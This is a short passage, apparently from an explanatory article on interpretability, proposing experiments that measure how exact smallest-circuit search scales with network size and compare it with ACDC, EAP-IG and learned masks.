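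Experiments could begin to answer the question sooner. Researchers could train networks of increasing size on the same tasks, use an exact method to find a smallest circuit in each, and record how the method's running time grows. They could also compare the sizes of these circuits with those that ACDC, EAP-IG and learned masks find. Hadad and colleagues have made a small start by comparing search methods on a network of 34 neurons.
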